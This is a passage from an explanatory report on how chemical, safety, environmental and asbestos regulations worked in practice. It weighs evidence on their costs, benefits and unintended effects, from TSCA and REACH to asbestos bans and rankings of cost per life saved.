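Furniture makers could switch from one poorly understood flame retardant to another partly because American law rarely required anyone to test them. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let about 62,000 chemicals already on the market stay there without a safety review. To restrict one, the EPA had to show that it posed an "unreasonable risk" and choose the least burdensome remedy. The agency could order a company to test a chemical only after showing that the chemical might be dangerous or that many people were exposed to it, and it often lacked the data to show either.

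Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, companies had to notify the EPA before making a new chemical, but they didn't have to test it for safety first, and most notices included no health data. In four decades, the EPA restricted only five existing chemicals and required testing of about 200. A court overturned most of its ban on asbestos. The law also favored old chemicals, because a company with a safer alternative had to go through a review that hadn't been required for the existing product.

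The law therefore failed mainly by changing little. In 2016, Congress dropped the law's least-burdensome test and required the EPA to make a finding on each new chemical's safety before companies can sell it.

The European Union had already moved the burden of proof to companies. Under REACH, a law in force since 2007, a company that makes or imports more than a tonne of a chemical a year must register it and supply safety data. Officials can then restrict dangerous uses. In 2003 the European Commission forecast direct costs of €2.3 billion over 11 years. Its 2018 review put the cost of registration at roughly €2.5 billion, with the last deadline still to come, so the forecast was too low, but not by a large margin.

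The benefits are much less certain. The European Chemicals Agency calculated that the restrictions proposed between 2016 and 2020 would bring health and environmental benefits of €2.1 billion a year and cost €0.5 billion. For earlier restrictions, it had calculated benefits of about €380 million and costs of about €290 million. These figures come largely from forecasts officials made when proposing the restrictions, not from later counts of illness. The OMB review of American rules found that such forecasts often overstate benefits.

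REACH has produced far more safety data than the American law did, but the data have gaps. Most of the company files the agency checked lacked required information, although it had deliberately picked files likely to have problems.

### Safety caps and careless parents

People can also move a danger from one product to another by changing their behaviour. In 1972 the FDA began to require child-resistant caps on aspirin and some other medicines. Viscusi (1985), in *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, found no downward shift in poisonings from the products with these caps and more poisonings from related products without them, a result he had first reported in 1984. He called this a "lulling effect". Some parents left the caps off because they were hard to open, and some became less careful about storing medicines because they thought the caps were childproof.

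The finding became a standard example of a rule backfiring. In a column that the Cato Institute quotes, John Stossel wrote that safety caps increased the number of children poisoned, and that a joint study by the Brookings Institution and the American Enterprise Institute found that safety rules "end up killing more people". He appears to mean the study by Hahn, Lutter and Viscusi, but it estimated that the 24 rules it covered, taken together, reduced deaths.

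Viscusi's own account was more cautious than the column's, acknowledging that he couldn't separate the effect of the caps from other changes in behaviour during the 1970s. For example, if parents were switching from aspirin to other painkillers anyway, poisonings from those painkillers would have risen even if the caps hadn't made parents less careful.

Later research found that the caps reduced child deaths. Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the CPSC, estimated that child-resistant packaging for prescription medicines saved about 460 children under five between 1974 and 1992, a 45 percent reduction in deaths, as Packaging World's *CR packaging matters* reports. Adding aspirin and later years brings the total to about 700, according to CPSC's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives*. These estimates adjust for how much medicine people used and for the general decline in accidental deaths among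 children.

The two findings are compatible, because Viscusi studied poisonings and Rodgers studied deaths. A child who takes longer to open a bottle may swallow fewer pills before an adult arrives, so the caps could prevent deaths without preventing many poisonings. Rodgers's estimates don't include any extra deaths from products without caps, where Viscusi thought the danger had moved. But deaths from accidental poisoning of any kind among American children under five fell from 216 in 1972 to around 50 a year in the early 1990s. They fell for several reasons, but such a large fall would be unlikely if the lulling effect had caused as many deaths as the caps prevented.

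### The Clean Air Act from 1970 to 1990

The EPA's 1997 study, *Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act, 1970 to 1990*, gives the largest estimate of benefits for any set of American rules, about $22 trillion against direct costs of $523 billion. Its range for total benefits is $5.6 trillion to $49.4 trillion (EPA 2015). Its central estimate of early deaths avoided is 205,000 in 1990 alone.

About three-quarters of the benefit, $16.6 trillion, comes from preventing deaths that the EPA attributed to particulate matter (fine particles of soot, dust and other pollution). The agency valued each death prevented at $4.8 million, based mostly on studies of workers' wages. But the people killed by particles are mostly elderly, so the study's outside reviewers wanted the EPA to show an alternative based on years of life lost. The table shows that result and two stricter tests, calculated from the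 study's figures.

| Benefits included | Total benefit | Benefit per dollar of cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All, as the EPA calculated them | $22.2 trillion | $42 |
| All, with deaths valued by years of life lost | $14.3 trillion | $27 |
| All except deaths from particles | $5.6 trillion | $11 |
| Only the effects of lead on health and IQ | $1.8 trillion | $3.50 |

The size of the benefit therefore depends heavily on one pollutant and one valuation, but the conclusion that benefits exceeded costs does not. On these figures, the reduction in lead alone was worth more than three times the Act's total cost.

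More seriously, every row relies on the EPA's estimate of what would have happened without the Act. The agency assumed that pollution controls would have stayed as they were in 1970 while the economy grew by 70 percent, though states would probably have tightened some of their own rules. Other government departments objected to this assumption and to the methods for counting and valuing deaths, but a court deadline left no time to settle the dispute. The published range leaves out the uncertainty about emissions and air quality, so it is too narrow. It also depends on the assumption that the link between particles and deaths is causal.

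The EPA anticipated objections like Lutter's that the benefit is implausibly large compared with household wealth. It argued that the right measure is the compensation people would demand for breathing much dirtier air, which can exceed what they could afford to pay. The principle is reasonable, but the agency based its value per death on the small risks people take at work, and that value may not apply to a change this large.

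The Act would fail a cost-benefit test only if about 98 percent of the estimated benefit were wrong. The direct costs leave out effects on investment and innovation, but these would have to be enormous for costs to match the benefit. The study is therefore good evidence that the benefit was larger than the cost.

### Japan's nuclear shutdown

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan gradually shut down all its nuclear reactors and burned more imported fossil fuel instead. Electricity prices rose by as much as 38 percent in some regions, and people used less heating. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) compared regions with different price increases and found that higher prices led to more deaths in very cold weather. They estimated 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities with 28 percent of Japan's population. If the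 rest of the country responded in the same way, the national total would be about 4,600. They compared this with the toll of the accident itself, which was roughly 1,230 deaths from the evacuation around the plant and almost none from radiation.

Closing the other reactors couldn't undo an accident that had already happened, so this comparison doesn't by itself show that the shutdown backfired. That depends on how many deaths from future accidents the shutdown prevented. If another accident would have killed about as many people as the first, the shutdown would have had to prevent three or four such accidents in four years to save lives on balance. That seems very unlikely, and the estimate leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution. The final version, *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021), has a more cautious title, but the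 case that the shutdown caused more deaths than it prevented is strong.

*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found even more deaths, though in summer. The government had asked people to save electricity, partly by using less air conditioning, and set different targets for different regions. The study found that these campaigns significantly increased deaths, especially on extremely hot days. Context, a news site, gives the study's estimate as 7,710 early deaths a year from 2011 to 2015, mostly among elderly people.

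The two studies differ on why people used less electricity. He and Tanaka attribute most of the reduction to the campaigns and other motives besides price, which suggests that higher prices mattered less than Neidell and colleagues thought. The shutdown was also not the only cause of the shortage, since the earthquake and tsunami had damaged power stations. But both studies measured actual deaths and found that people died because they used less energy to heat or cool their homes.

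### Do costly rules kill by making people poorer?

The deaths in Japan resemble those in the earlier argument that expensive rules kill people by lowering incomes. A rule should still reduce deaths overall if its cost per life saved is below a certain threshold. Published estimates of that threshold range from $30 million to more than $100 million.

The Clean Air Act easily passes this test. It cost $26 billion in 1990. Even at the low threshold of one death per $30 million in costs, the lost income would have caused about 870 deaths, compared with the 205,000 the EPA estimated the Act prevented. The Act would have caused more deaths than it prevented only if the EPA's estimate was more than 200 times too high.

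The argument also omits the money people gain when a rule makes them healthier, because they earn more and spend less on medical care. In the EPA's study, the higher earnings and lower school costs from protecting children's IQs come to $399 billion. Savings on hospital stays and treatment for high blood pressure add $155 billion, for a total of $554 billion, slightly more than the Act's direct cost. If those estimates are right, the Act may not have made Americans poorer.

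Some rules do fail the test. Viscusi and Gayer estimate that the drinking water limits for atrazine and alachlor cost $274 billion per life saved. If every $100 million in costs causes one death, a rule with that ratio would cause about 2,700 deaths for each one it prevented. The actual numbers would be small, because a rule costing $100 million a year would cause about one death a year while saving one life every 2,700 years.

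The threshold is an average based on the assumption that people cut back a little on everything, but some cutbacks are much more dangerous than others. A family that pays more for furniture can buy a cheaper couch, but an elderly person who can't afford heating may die in a cold week. A rule that raises the price of heating, medicine or food could therefore cause deaths at a far lower cost than $100 million each, especially if the poor bear most of that cost.

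## Asbestos: long-delayed disease and late regulation

Asbestos is a cheap fibrous mineral that resists fire and heat, and by the 1950s it was in ships, brakes, pipes and many large buildings. Inhaling the fibres can cause scarring of the lungs (asbestosis), lung cancer, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that usually kills within about a year. All three diseases typically take decades to appear. Restrictions on asbestos have very probably reduced mesothelioma among people who started work after they took effect, but researchers couldn't show this until decades later.

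### Early warnings and weak rules

British factory inspectors were reporting harm from asbestos dust by 1898. In *Asbestos*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, Gee and Greenberg describe a 33-year-old worker who saw a London doctor in 1899. The man said that ten people had been working in his room when he started and that he was the only one still alive, but nobody checked his story. By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

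Strong evidence of lung disease came in 1930 from a British government survey of 363 asbestos workers. A quarter of them had asbestosis, and the rate rose from zero among those with less than four years in the job to two-thirds among those with at least 20. The true rates were probably higher, because the survey missed people who had already left through illness. Britain responded in 1931 with the world's first rules on asbestos dust. The rules covered parts of the manufacturing process but not the insulators and builders who used the products, and inspectors brought only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968.

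Proof that asbestos caused cancer took longer. Richard Doll reported in 1955 that people who had worked with asbestos for 20 years at a factory in Rochdale had ten times the usual risk of lung cancer. In 1960 researchers in South Africa found earlier asbestos exposure in 45 of 47 people with mesothelioma, some of whom had played on mine waste as children. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma, yet use kept growing. *Asbestos and disease* (Järvholm and Burdorf, 2024) reports that American consumption peaked at about 800,000 tons in 1973 and world consumption at about 4.7 million tons in 1980.

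### Why a study made ten years later finds nothing

Latency is the time between exposure to a hazard and the harm it causes. For asbestos, it averages 20 to 25 years for lung cancer and about 40 for mesothelioma. Suppose that mesothelioma always appears exactly 40 years after exposure, and that exposure rises steadily until the end of 1975, when a rule cuts it by 90 percent. Without the rule, exposure would have stayed at the 1975 level.

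| Year of death | Year of exposure | Deaths without the rule | Deaths with the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1975 | 1935 | 20 | 20 |
| 1985 | 1945 | 40 | 40 |
| 1995 | 1955 | 60 | 60 |
| 2005 | 1965 | 80 | 80 |
| 2015 | 1975 | 100 | 100 |
| 2025 | 1985 | 100 | 10 |

A before-and-after study conducted in 1985 would find that deaths had doubled since the rule. Adding a comparison country wouldn't help, because deaths there would also reflect exposure in 1945. In reality, latency varies from person to person, so the benefit appears sooner and more gradually, but it still takes decades.

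Early studies found no clear benefit from reducing asbestos use. Many European countries cut their use sharply around 1980, but *The European mesothelioma epidemic*, a forecast published in 1999, found no sign of the reduction in deaths up to 1994. In Sweden, asbestos imports collapsed in the mid-1970s. Jarvholm, Englund and Albin (1999), in *Pleural mesothelioma in Sweden*, found no obvious reduction in risk by 1995 and wrote that nobody could evaluate the country's measures against asbestos until about 2005. In Britain, mesothelioma deaths levelled off at around 2,500 a year in the 2010s, ten times the number in the early 1970s, and had fallen to 2,146 by 2024, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026*.

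Latency can also make a rule look better than it was. Kerger (2018), in *Longevity and pleural mesothelioma*, found that the rate of the disease among American men under 75 peaked in 1978–82 and then fell rapidly. Those men had mostly breathed asbestos dust decades earlier, many of them in wartime shipyards. Someone comparing the 1980 and 1990 rates might still have credited the decline to OSHA, which set its first asbestos limits in 1971 and 1972.

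Gee and Greenberg describe a related problem they call the "latency lacuna". By the time researchers can measure the harm from a given level of dust, factories have become cleaner, and managers can say that the new level is safe. The London doctor made this argument to a government inquiry in 1906. In 1964 researchers studying the Rochdale factory suggested that its special dangers might have disappeared completely. Nobody could check either statement for another 20 years or more.

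### The American workplace limit

OSHA cut the amount of asbestos it allowed in workplace air by a factor of 120 between 1971 and 1994. The last column of the table gives the agency's estimates of the risk from 45 years of work at some of those limits.

| Year in force | Limit (fibres per cubic centimetre) | Extra cancer deaths per 1,000 workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1971 | 12 | |
| 1972 | 5 | |
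| 1976 | 2 | 64 |
| 1986 | 0.2 | 6.7 |
| 1994 | 0.1 | 3.4 |

The early limits were so high partly because regulators were trying to prevent asbestosis rather than cancer. Britain chose the same limit of 2 fibres in 1969, aiming to keep asbestosis to 1 percent of workers after 50 years. The cancer researcher Julian Peto later told a government inquiry that about 10 percent would get it. In 1983 OSHA issued an emergency limit of 0.5, but a federal appeals court overturned it, and the tighter permanent limit took another three years.

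OSHA estimates that lowering the limit from 2 fibres per cubic centimetre to 0.2 prevents about 57 deaths per 1,000 workers, and that lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 prevents about three more. It extrapolated these figures from people who breathed far more dust. Nobody has yet measured the effect of the 1994 limit on mesothelioma, and a worker first exposed to asbestos that year would typically not fall ill until the 2030s.

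### People born too late for heavy exposure

The best evidence that restrictions worked comes from comparing people of the same age who were born at different times. Järvholm and Burdorf (2015), in *Emerging evidence that the ban on asbestos use is reducing the occurrence*, compared Swedes born in 1955–79, most of whom started work after asbestos use had collapsed, with Swedes born in the 1940s. Men in the later-born group had an 84 percent lower risk of mesothelioma of the chest lining (95 percent confidence interval 75 to 89 percent). Women in that group had a 53 percent lower risk, though that estimate is much less certain.

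The younger Swedes had 35 cases of mesothelioma between 1988 and 2012, but would have had about 155 at the older group's rates, according to Atlas of Science's *Ban of asbestos has saved lives*. The 120 cases avoided are a small part of the eventual benefit, because nobody in the younger group had yet reached 58 and most mesothelioma develops later. The figure also excludes lung cancer. Asbestos has usually caused at least three lung cancers for each mesothelioma in heavily exposed workers, but smoking causes so many more lung cancers that a fall in the asbestos cases is hard to detect.

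British death rates follow the same pattern. At any given age, they are highest among men born in 1935–39, who were young when asbestos use peaked, and tend to be lower for each group born later.

This design can't separate the law's effect from the effects of other changes for people starting work in the late 1970s. Swedish unions and construction employers agreed to stop using asbestos in new buildings in the mid-1970s, and the shipbuilding industry collapsed at about the same time. *Incidence, mortality and survival in malignant pleural mesothelioma before and after asbestos* (Hemminki, Försti and colleagues, 2021) compares Sweden with its neighbours and suggests that the shipbuilding collapse helped make Sweden one of the first countries where mesothelioma declined.

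| Country | Use around 1970 (tons) | Use in 1980 | Ban | Peak rate among men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sweden | 18,646 | 1,200 tons | 1986 | Early 1990s |
| Denmark | 28,627 | About half | Early 1980s, with exceptions | About 1997 |
| Norway | 7,962 | Almost none | Early 1980s | 2003 |
| Finland | 12,035 | About half | 1992 | 2006 |

Finland banned asbestos last, and its rates of asbestos disease peaked last, as we would expect if bans reduce disease. But Norway gave up asbestos as early as Sweden did, and its rates peaked about a decade later. Hemminki and colleagues suggest that this was because so many Norwegians were sailors, who lived among asbestos already built into ships. Sweden's rates also seem to have peaked too early for the cuts in asbestos use in the 1970s to explain fully. With only four countries, we can learn little from the dates of the bans alone.

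### Bans, lawsuits and falling demand

*Recent Mortality from Pleural Mesothelioma, Historical Patterns of Asbestos Use, and Adoption* (Nishikawa, Takahashi and colleagues, 2008) studied 31 countries. Where asbestos use had fallen most between 1970 and 1985, mesothelioma deaths later rose least or declined. The change in use accounted for about half of the variation between countries, which strongly supports the idea that using less asbestos leads to less disease.

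It is harder to tell whether bans reduced use. In the countries that adopted bans by 1995, use per person fell by more than 99 percent between 1983 and 1995. Nishikawa and colleagues say use fell about twice as fast there as elsewhere, but they averaged each fall as a share of the starting level, which hides how different the final levels were. Their figures imply that use fell by only about 60 percent in countries that never adopted a ban, so those countries still used a good deal of asbestos when the early adopters used almost none.

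Asbestos use had started falling before the first national bans. A government can ban a product more easily when few firms still depend on it, so falling demand may have led to bans as well as resulted from them.

In the United States, asbestos consumption fell without a general ban, from about 800,000 tons in 1973 to 217,000 in 1983, 32,000 in 1993 and 4,600 in 2003. Several pressures began at almost the same time. OSHA tightened its exposure limit in 1972, and the government banned spraying asbestos in 1973. That year a federal appeals court also decided *Borel*, an insulation worker's case that, according to Gelman's *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (2026), "opened the modern era of asbestos litigation". Nobody has convincingly separated the effects of regulation, lawsuits and customers' own fears. The most plausible reading is that these pressures removed most asbestos from the market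 and bans mainly got rid of the rest sooner.

Lawsuits were a poor substitute for early regulation, because the long delay before disease appears weakens the threat of being sued. A manager who exposed workers in 1950 could expect to retire before the claims arrived. Profits at the British firm Turner Brothers peaked in 1965 at almost £9 million a year, and in 1994 the firm arranged to pay up to £1 billion in claims.

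### What bans cost, and what waiting cost

Allen, Baez and colleagues (2018), in *Trends and the Economic Effect of Asbestos Bans and Decline in Asbestos*, used difference in differences to test whether national bans slowed economic growth, and found no significant effect. This is weak evidence that bans are harmless to growth, because their central estimate appears to be a fall of 1.2 percentage points a year, with uncertainty just as large. A fall of that size is implausible for such a small industry. They acknowledge that national figures could hide serious damage to a mining town.

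They also looked at Quebec, where the last two Canadian asbestos mines closed in 2011. Employment in the two surrounding regions fell by about 16,000 and recovered within two years. But the mines employed only hundreds of people by then, so most of the fall and recovery must have had other causes. The better argument that bans were affordable is that substitutes for most uses were on sale by the 1970s. Some American oil refineries were already insulating their pipes with mineral wool in the 1940s.

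Estimates of the cost of waiting are much larger, though also rough. Gee and Greenberg cite a Dutch study, done for Greenpeace, of what would have happened if the Netherlands had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993. Experts had accepted the link with mesothelioma shortly before 1965.

| Netherlands, 1969–2030 | Expected with the 1993 ban | Avoided by a ban in 1965 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Victims | 52,600 | 34,000 |
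| Building and compensation costs | 67 billion guilders | 41 billion guilders (about €19 billion) |

About 18,600 people would still have fallen ill, because they had already breathed the dust. The estimated saving doesn't appear to account for the cost of using substitutes from 1965, when some of them were worse or more expensive. It also depends on long-range forecasts of disease, which can be too high. In 1995 British researchers predicted that male mesothelioma deaths would peak at 2,700 to 3,300 a year, but these deaths averaged about 2,100 a year in the 2010s. Even if the Dutch study overstated the saving in lives by half, an earlier ban would have spared more than 20,000 people.

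Asbestos still costs some countries money. *Asbestos-Related Disorders in Germany* puts the cost there at €500 million a year. Allen and colleagues cite yearly estimates for the United States of $1.9 billion for treating mesothelioma, $3 billion for dealing with asbestos in buildings and $2.3 billion for litigation.

Compensation for victims was especially wasteful in the United States. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that companies and insurers had spent $70 billion on claims from about 730,000 people by 2002, of which claimants kept only about 42 cents per dollar. Johns Manville, the world's largest asbestos company, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 while still profitable, and at least 72 other firms had done the same by 2004. Claims from the United States, many of them over asbestos, also nearly ruined the Lloyd's of London insurance market. A former Johns Manville director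 later wrote that research, warnings and rigorous dust control would probably have saved lives and the company.

### Asbestos in buildings

The case against asbestos rules is strongest for removing undisturbed material. In 1986 Congress required American schools to look for asbestos and plan how to manage it. The law didn't require them to remove material in good condition, but many schools and other building owners did.

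The Health Effects Institute, a research body funded by the EPA and industry, estimated in a 1991 review that typical levels in school air would cause about six cancer deaths per million pupils. The comparable figure was 2,000 per million for workers exposed for 20 years at 0.1 fibres per cubic centimetre, the limit OSHA later adopted. In a school of 1,000 pupils, six per million comes to 0.006 deaths. If removal costs $1 million, that is about $170 million per death avoided, though counting later generations of pupils would lower the figure. Careless removal can also leave more fibres in the air than before, and it exposes the workers who do it. In 1990 the EPA advised that removal was often not the best choice.

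Asbestos in buildings is still dangerous to people who cut or drill into it. A British study attributed about 46 percent of mesotheliomas in men born in the 1940s to building work, including 17 percent to carpentry. Damaged material can harm bystanders too. Gee and Greenberg describe a surgeon who died of mesothelioma at 47 after using tunnels with broken pipe insulation as a student at a London hospital. These cases justify finding the asbestos, repairing what is damaged and warning tradespeople, measures that cost far less than removing all the asbestos.

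### The 1989 ban and its successor

In 1989 the EPA banned most products containing asbestos, in stages. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required the EPA to weigh milder measures before choosing a ban, and the court found that it had not done so properly. The court also found that the EPA had not shown that substitutes were safer. In particular, the agency had not addressed evidence that replacement brakes might cause more road deaths.

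The court also objected to the price of some parts of the ban, using the EPA's forecasts.

| Ban on | Cost | Deaths prevented | Cost per death prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asbestos pipe | $128–227 million | 3 | $43–76 million |
| Roof coatings | $46–181 million | 3.33 | $14–54 million |
| Shingles | $23–34 million | 0.32 | $72–106 million |
| All products | $450–800 million | 148–202 | $2–5 million |

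The three product bans accounted for about half of the total cost and less than 5 percent of the lives saved. Broughel and Viscusi estimate the cost per life saved at which a rule causes as many deaths, by reducing incomes, as it prevents. In today's prices, the bans on pipe and shingles come close to or exceed that level. The ban as a whole would cost at most about $14 million per life saved in today's prices, roughly the value that the Department of Transportation now uses. The court had good reason to question the three bans, but its decision also removed the parts of the rule that were probably worthwhile.

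Latency complicates even this calculation, because economists usually give less weight to later benefits. Preventing a death 40 years from now counts as much as preventing 0.31 deaths today at a discount rate of 3 percent a year, and 0.02 deaths at 10 percent. A table that Stephen Breyer reproduced in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) listed the 1989 ban at $110.7 million per life saved, more than 20 times the EPA's figures. Discounting at 10 percent could explain nearly all of that gap, and the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling later showed that it was the reason for many of the table's highest numbers.

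American asbestos use kept falling after the court's decision, so the ban would probably have saved fewer lives and cost less than the EPA forecast. Carmakers stopped using asbestos brakes without any obvious rise in road deaths.

In March 2024, the EPA used a law that Congress had revised in 2016 to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American firms still imported. The banned products include diaphragms for making chlorine, gaskets for chemical plants and some vehicle brakes, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. In June 2025, the Trump administration said it would reconsider the rule. A month later, it dropped that plan and said it might issue guidance instead, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025).

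Industry groups challenged the ban as too strict, while a union and several health organisations challenged it as too weak. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges because none of the groups had shown it had the right to sue. The ban therefore stands, but the court didn't decide whether it is lawful. In the opinion, *Texas Chemistry Council versus United States Environmental Protection Agency*, Engelhardt (2026) notes that another panel of the court had recently struck down a similar EPA rule. That rule covered the solvent methylene chloride, as Bergeson (2026) describes in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride*.

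The new ban will reduce total exposure only slightly, since the United States consumed just 290 tons of asbestos in 2022. It doesn't cover the asbestos already in buildings.

### Challenger and the World Trade Center

In two popular stories, asbestos restrictions caused disasters. In one, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986 because NASA had to give up an asbestos putty that protected the rubber seals in its booster rockets. NASA did switch brands after the maker of the original putty stopped producing it over concerns about asbestos, but by most accounts the new putty also contained asbestos.

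The presidential commission that investigated the accident blamed a faulty joint design that was too sensitive to several factors, including cold, and criticised the decision to launch in unusually cold weather. It also found that the putty could affect how the seals worked, but hot gas had already damaged a seal in 1981, before the switch. Damage became more frequent after the switch, but NASA had also raised the pressure of a leak test at about the same time, which could blow holes in the putty, so the increase doesn't show that the new brand was worse.

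There is no good evidence for the other story, that the World Trade Center would have stood longer in 2001 if its builders had used asbestos fireproofing throughout. They sprayed it on roughly the lowest 40 floors of the north tower, then switched in 1970 to a product without asbestos because New York City was about to ban asbestos spraying. The planes hit far above those floors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology concluded in 2005 that the towers would probably have survived the impacts and fires if the crashes hadn't knocked so much fireproofing off the steel. It did not blame the lack of asbestos, and an asbestos coating might also have come off when aircraft debris hit it.

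Even if asbestos would have saved all of the roughly 2,700 people killed in the World Trade Center towers, that wouldn't show that restricting it did more harm than good. Järvholm and Burdorf's 2024 review cites an estimate that asbestos was killing 12,000 to 15,000 Americans a year. Limits on spraying could have prevented only some of those deaths, but they applied to every new building in the country.

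## Features that separated rules that paid off from rules that did not

Removing lead from petrol was worth far more than it cost, while California's fire standard for furniture may have done more harm than good. Rules seem to have done best when they required measures that already worked and when officials corrected them after seeing early results. But this pattern comes from a few well-known cases, and both features have exceptions.

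### Ranking rules by cost per life saved

In *A Review of the Record* (1986), John Morrall, an economist at OMB, ranked 44 federal rules by cost per life saved. Agencies had issued 26 of the rules, proposed 10 and rejected 8. The cost per life saved ranged from $100,000 for collapsible steering columns to $72 billion for a proposed limit on formaldehyde at work.

Morrall thought that about half of the 26 issued rules were worth their cost. Ten of the 26 cost $19 million or more per life saved, while studies of what people would pay for safety valued saving a life at $9.7 million at most. Four vehicle standards accounted for three-quarters of the 5,381 lives a year that the issued rules were expected to save, while six of the EPA's seven issued rules were expected to save a total of five lives a year.

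The biggest difference was between rules to prevent accidents and rules to prevent cancer. Among issued and proposed rules, the median cost per life saved was $500,000 for safety rules and $37.6 million for cancer rules. The gap surprised Morrall because economists had been urging OSHA to concentrate on disease, reasoning that workers can see a dangerous machine but not a dangerous chemical. He attributed much of the gap to the laws, which required "reasonable" safety measures but near-absolute protection from toxic substances.

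*Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs, 1995) found a similar divide among a much larger set of 587 measures. They ranged from ones that saved more money than they cost to ones that cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical treatments, $48,000 for injury prevention and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

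Critics of regulation cited Morrall's table for years before anyone examined it closely. In *Regulatory costs of mythic proportions* (1998), Heinzerling pointed out that many of the most expensive rules had never taken effect. Agencies had rejected some of them because the benefits didn't justify the costs, which is what the critics wanted agencies to do. Morrall's figures were also forecasts, as he had acknowledged, and he had replaced some of the agencies' risk estimates with lower ones.

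Heinzerling's most important objection was to the discounting of future lives. Morrall estimated that OSHA's 1978 limit on arsenic would save 11.7 lives a year, but he discounted them at 10 percent for each year of delay, which left 0.35 and implies a delay of about 37 years. At 3 percent, the figure would have been 3.9, and the rule's estimated cost per life saved would have been about one-eleventh as high. Heinzerling found that without either of Morrall's adjustments, all but two of the 44 rules cost less than $5 million per life saved.

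Morrall had a good reason to discount lives in some way. If an analyst discounts costs but not lives, a rule that saves 100 people in ten years looks better than an equally expensive one that saves 99 people now. John Donohue also defended discounting lives against Heinzerling in *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting* (1999). But the principle of discounting lives doesn't justify a rate as high as 10 percent, and the high rate produces many of the extreme figures.

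Heinzerling's alternative has a weakness too, because it relies on the agencies' own estimates of benefits. OMB later found that agencies overestimated benefits far more often than they underestimated them. Heinzerling acknowledged that her figures and Morrall's both depend on contested choices about values and leave out illnesses nobody could count, as well as damage to nature.

Some of Morrall's findings still hold. Even on Heinzerling's figures, the cost per life saved varies about fifty-fold among the 42 cheaper rules. Later estimates also support both ends of his list, since better steering columns saved many lives and OSHA greatly overestimated the benefits of its formaldehyde rule.

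The gap between safety and cancer rules is probably also real, but it is much smaller than it first appeared. If every cancer rule had the same delay as the arsenic rule, the gap would shrink from 75-fold to about sevenfold at a discount rate of 3 percent, and to about twofold with no discounting. Tengs's collection offers only partial confirmation, because it includes any analysed strategy, whether or not it was adopted.

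A low cost per life saved doesn't prove that an agency chose well. Viscusi and Gayer, in Regulation, list aviation rules that cost $2.2 million or less per life. They suggest that the Department of Transportation had undervalued lives and so passed up other worthwhile rules. Parts of a rule can also be wasteful even when its average cost per life is low. OSHA expected its grain dust rule to save most lives at large export elevators but to impose most of its cost on small country ones.

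### The harm, the path and the remedy

Rules can do more good when they target a large harm that officials can already measure. Road deaths and lead in children's blood were both such harms, and rules reduced them. But Norway's car inspections also targeted road accidents and had no measurable benefit. Waiting until a harm can be measured can also be a mistake, since the FDA held back thalidomide before anyone knew that it deformed babies.

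Rules also seem to do better when compliance reduces the hazard directly. OSHA's grain dust rule required elevators to clean the areas where sparks were most likely as soon as the dust was an eighth of an inch deep, which left less dust to explode. The Office of Technology Assessment found that deaths and injuries had fallen about as much as OSHA forecast, although it had only a few years of data. California's furniture rule worked less directly, because treated foam helps only if the fire is still small when it reaches the foam.

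A long delay before a rule's benefits show makes the rule hard to evaluate, but it doesn't necessarily make the rule less likely to succeed. Mesothelioma takes decades to appear after exposure to asbestos, yet restrictions on asbestos very probably reduced it.

Whether the remedy was already proven looks more important. Researchers had good evidence that seat belts protect people in crashes before states required drivers to wear them. Nobody had comparable evidence for flame retardants in furniture foam. In its lead rule, OSHA counted on new smelting technology that never became established.

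But if OSHA had insisted on proof that firms could comply, it might never have issued its vinyl chloride rule, which plants met quickly. That rule suggests a distinction between proof that firms can comply and proof that a rule will improve safety. OSHA knew that less vinyl chloride would mean less cancer, and was unsure only about how firms would reduce it. With flame retardants, nobody had established the safety benefit.

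### Flexible methods and time to adapt

Economists usually prefer performance standards, which set a result, or a price on pollution over design standards, which prescribe equipment. Viscusi and colleagues cite coal-fired power plants that had to install scrubbers, devices that remove sulphur from smoke, even though burning cleaner coal would often have cut pollution as much for less money. Lobbyists from coal regions that stood to lose business had helped shape the requirement. When Congress later let plants trade permits and choose their own methods, the cost was far below early industry forecasts.

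Performance standards can fail if they require the wrong result. California's furniture rule let manufacturers pass its flame test by any method, and they used chemicals that were of little use in a real fire. The first airbag test, which used an adult-sized dummy, led to bags that could kill a child. The seat belt rule, by contrast, required a specific device, and it has saved more lives than any other vehicle rule.

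Flexible rules can also be harder to enforce. Viscusi and colleagues note that giving workers ear protection is much cheaper than making machines quieter. But an inspector can measure a machine's noise on any visit, whereas ear protection works only if workers wear it all day.

Time to adapt helped refiners, which saved lead credits and spread out their investment, but not lead smelters, most of which never met OSHA's limit despite having five years to do so. Extra time can also lead to many deaths, as it did while governments put off banning asbestos.

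### Enforcement, revision and old products

OSHA's inspections reduced serious injuries at workplaces with unusually high injury rates. Britain's first asbestos rules, by contrast, did not cover insulators or builders. But strict enforcement isn't always necessary. Most American hospitals voluntarily cut ethylene oxide levels well below the legal limit.

Officials can fix a flawed rule by revising it. When NHTSA changed its airbag test, the rule became much less dangerous and kept most of its benefits. California, by contrast, kept its flame test for 38 years. But revisions also add costs, which are highest for projects that take years to finish. American nuclear regulators often changed their requirements while plants were half-built, so builders had to redo completed work.

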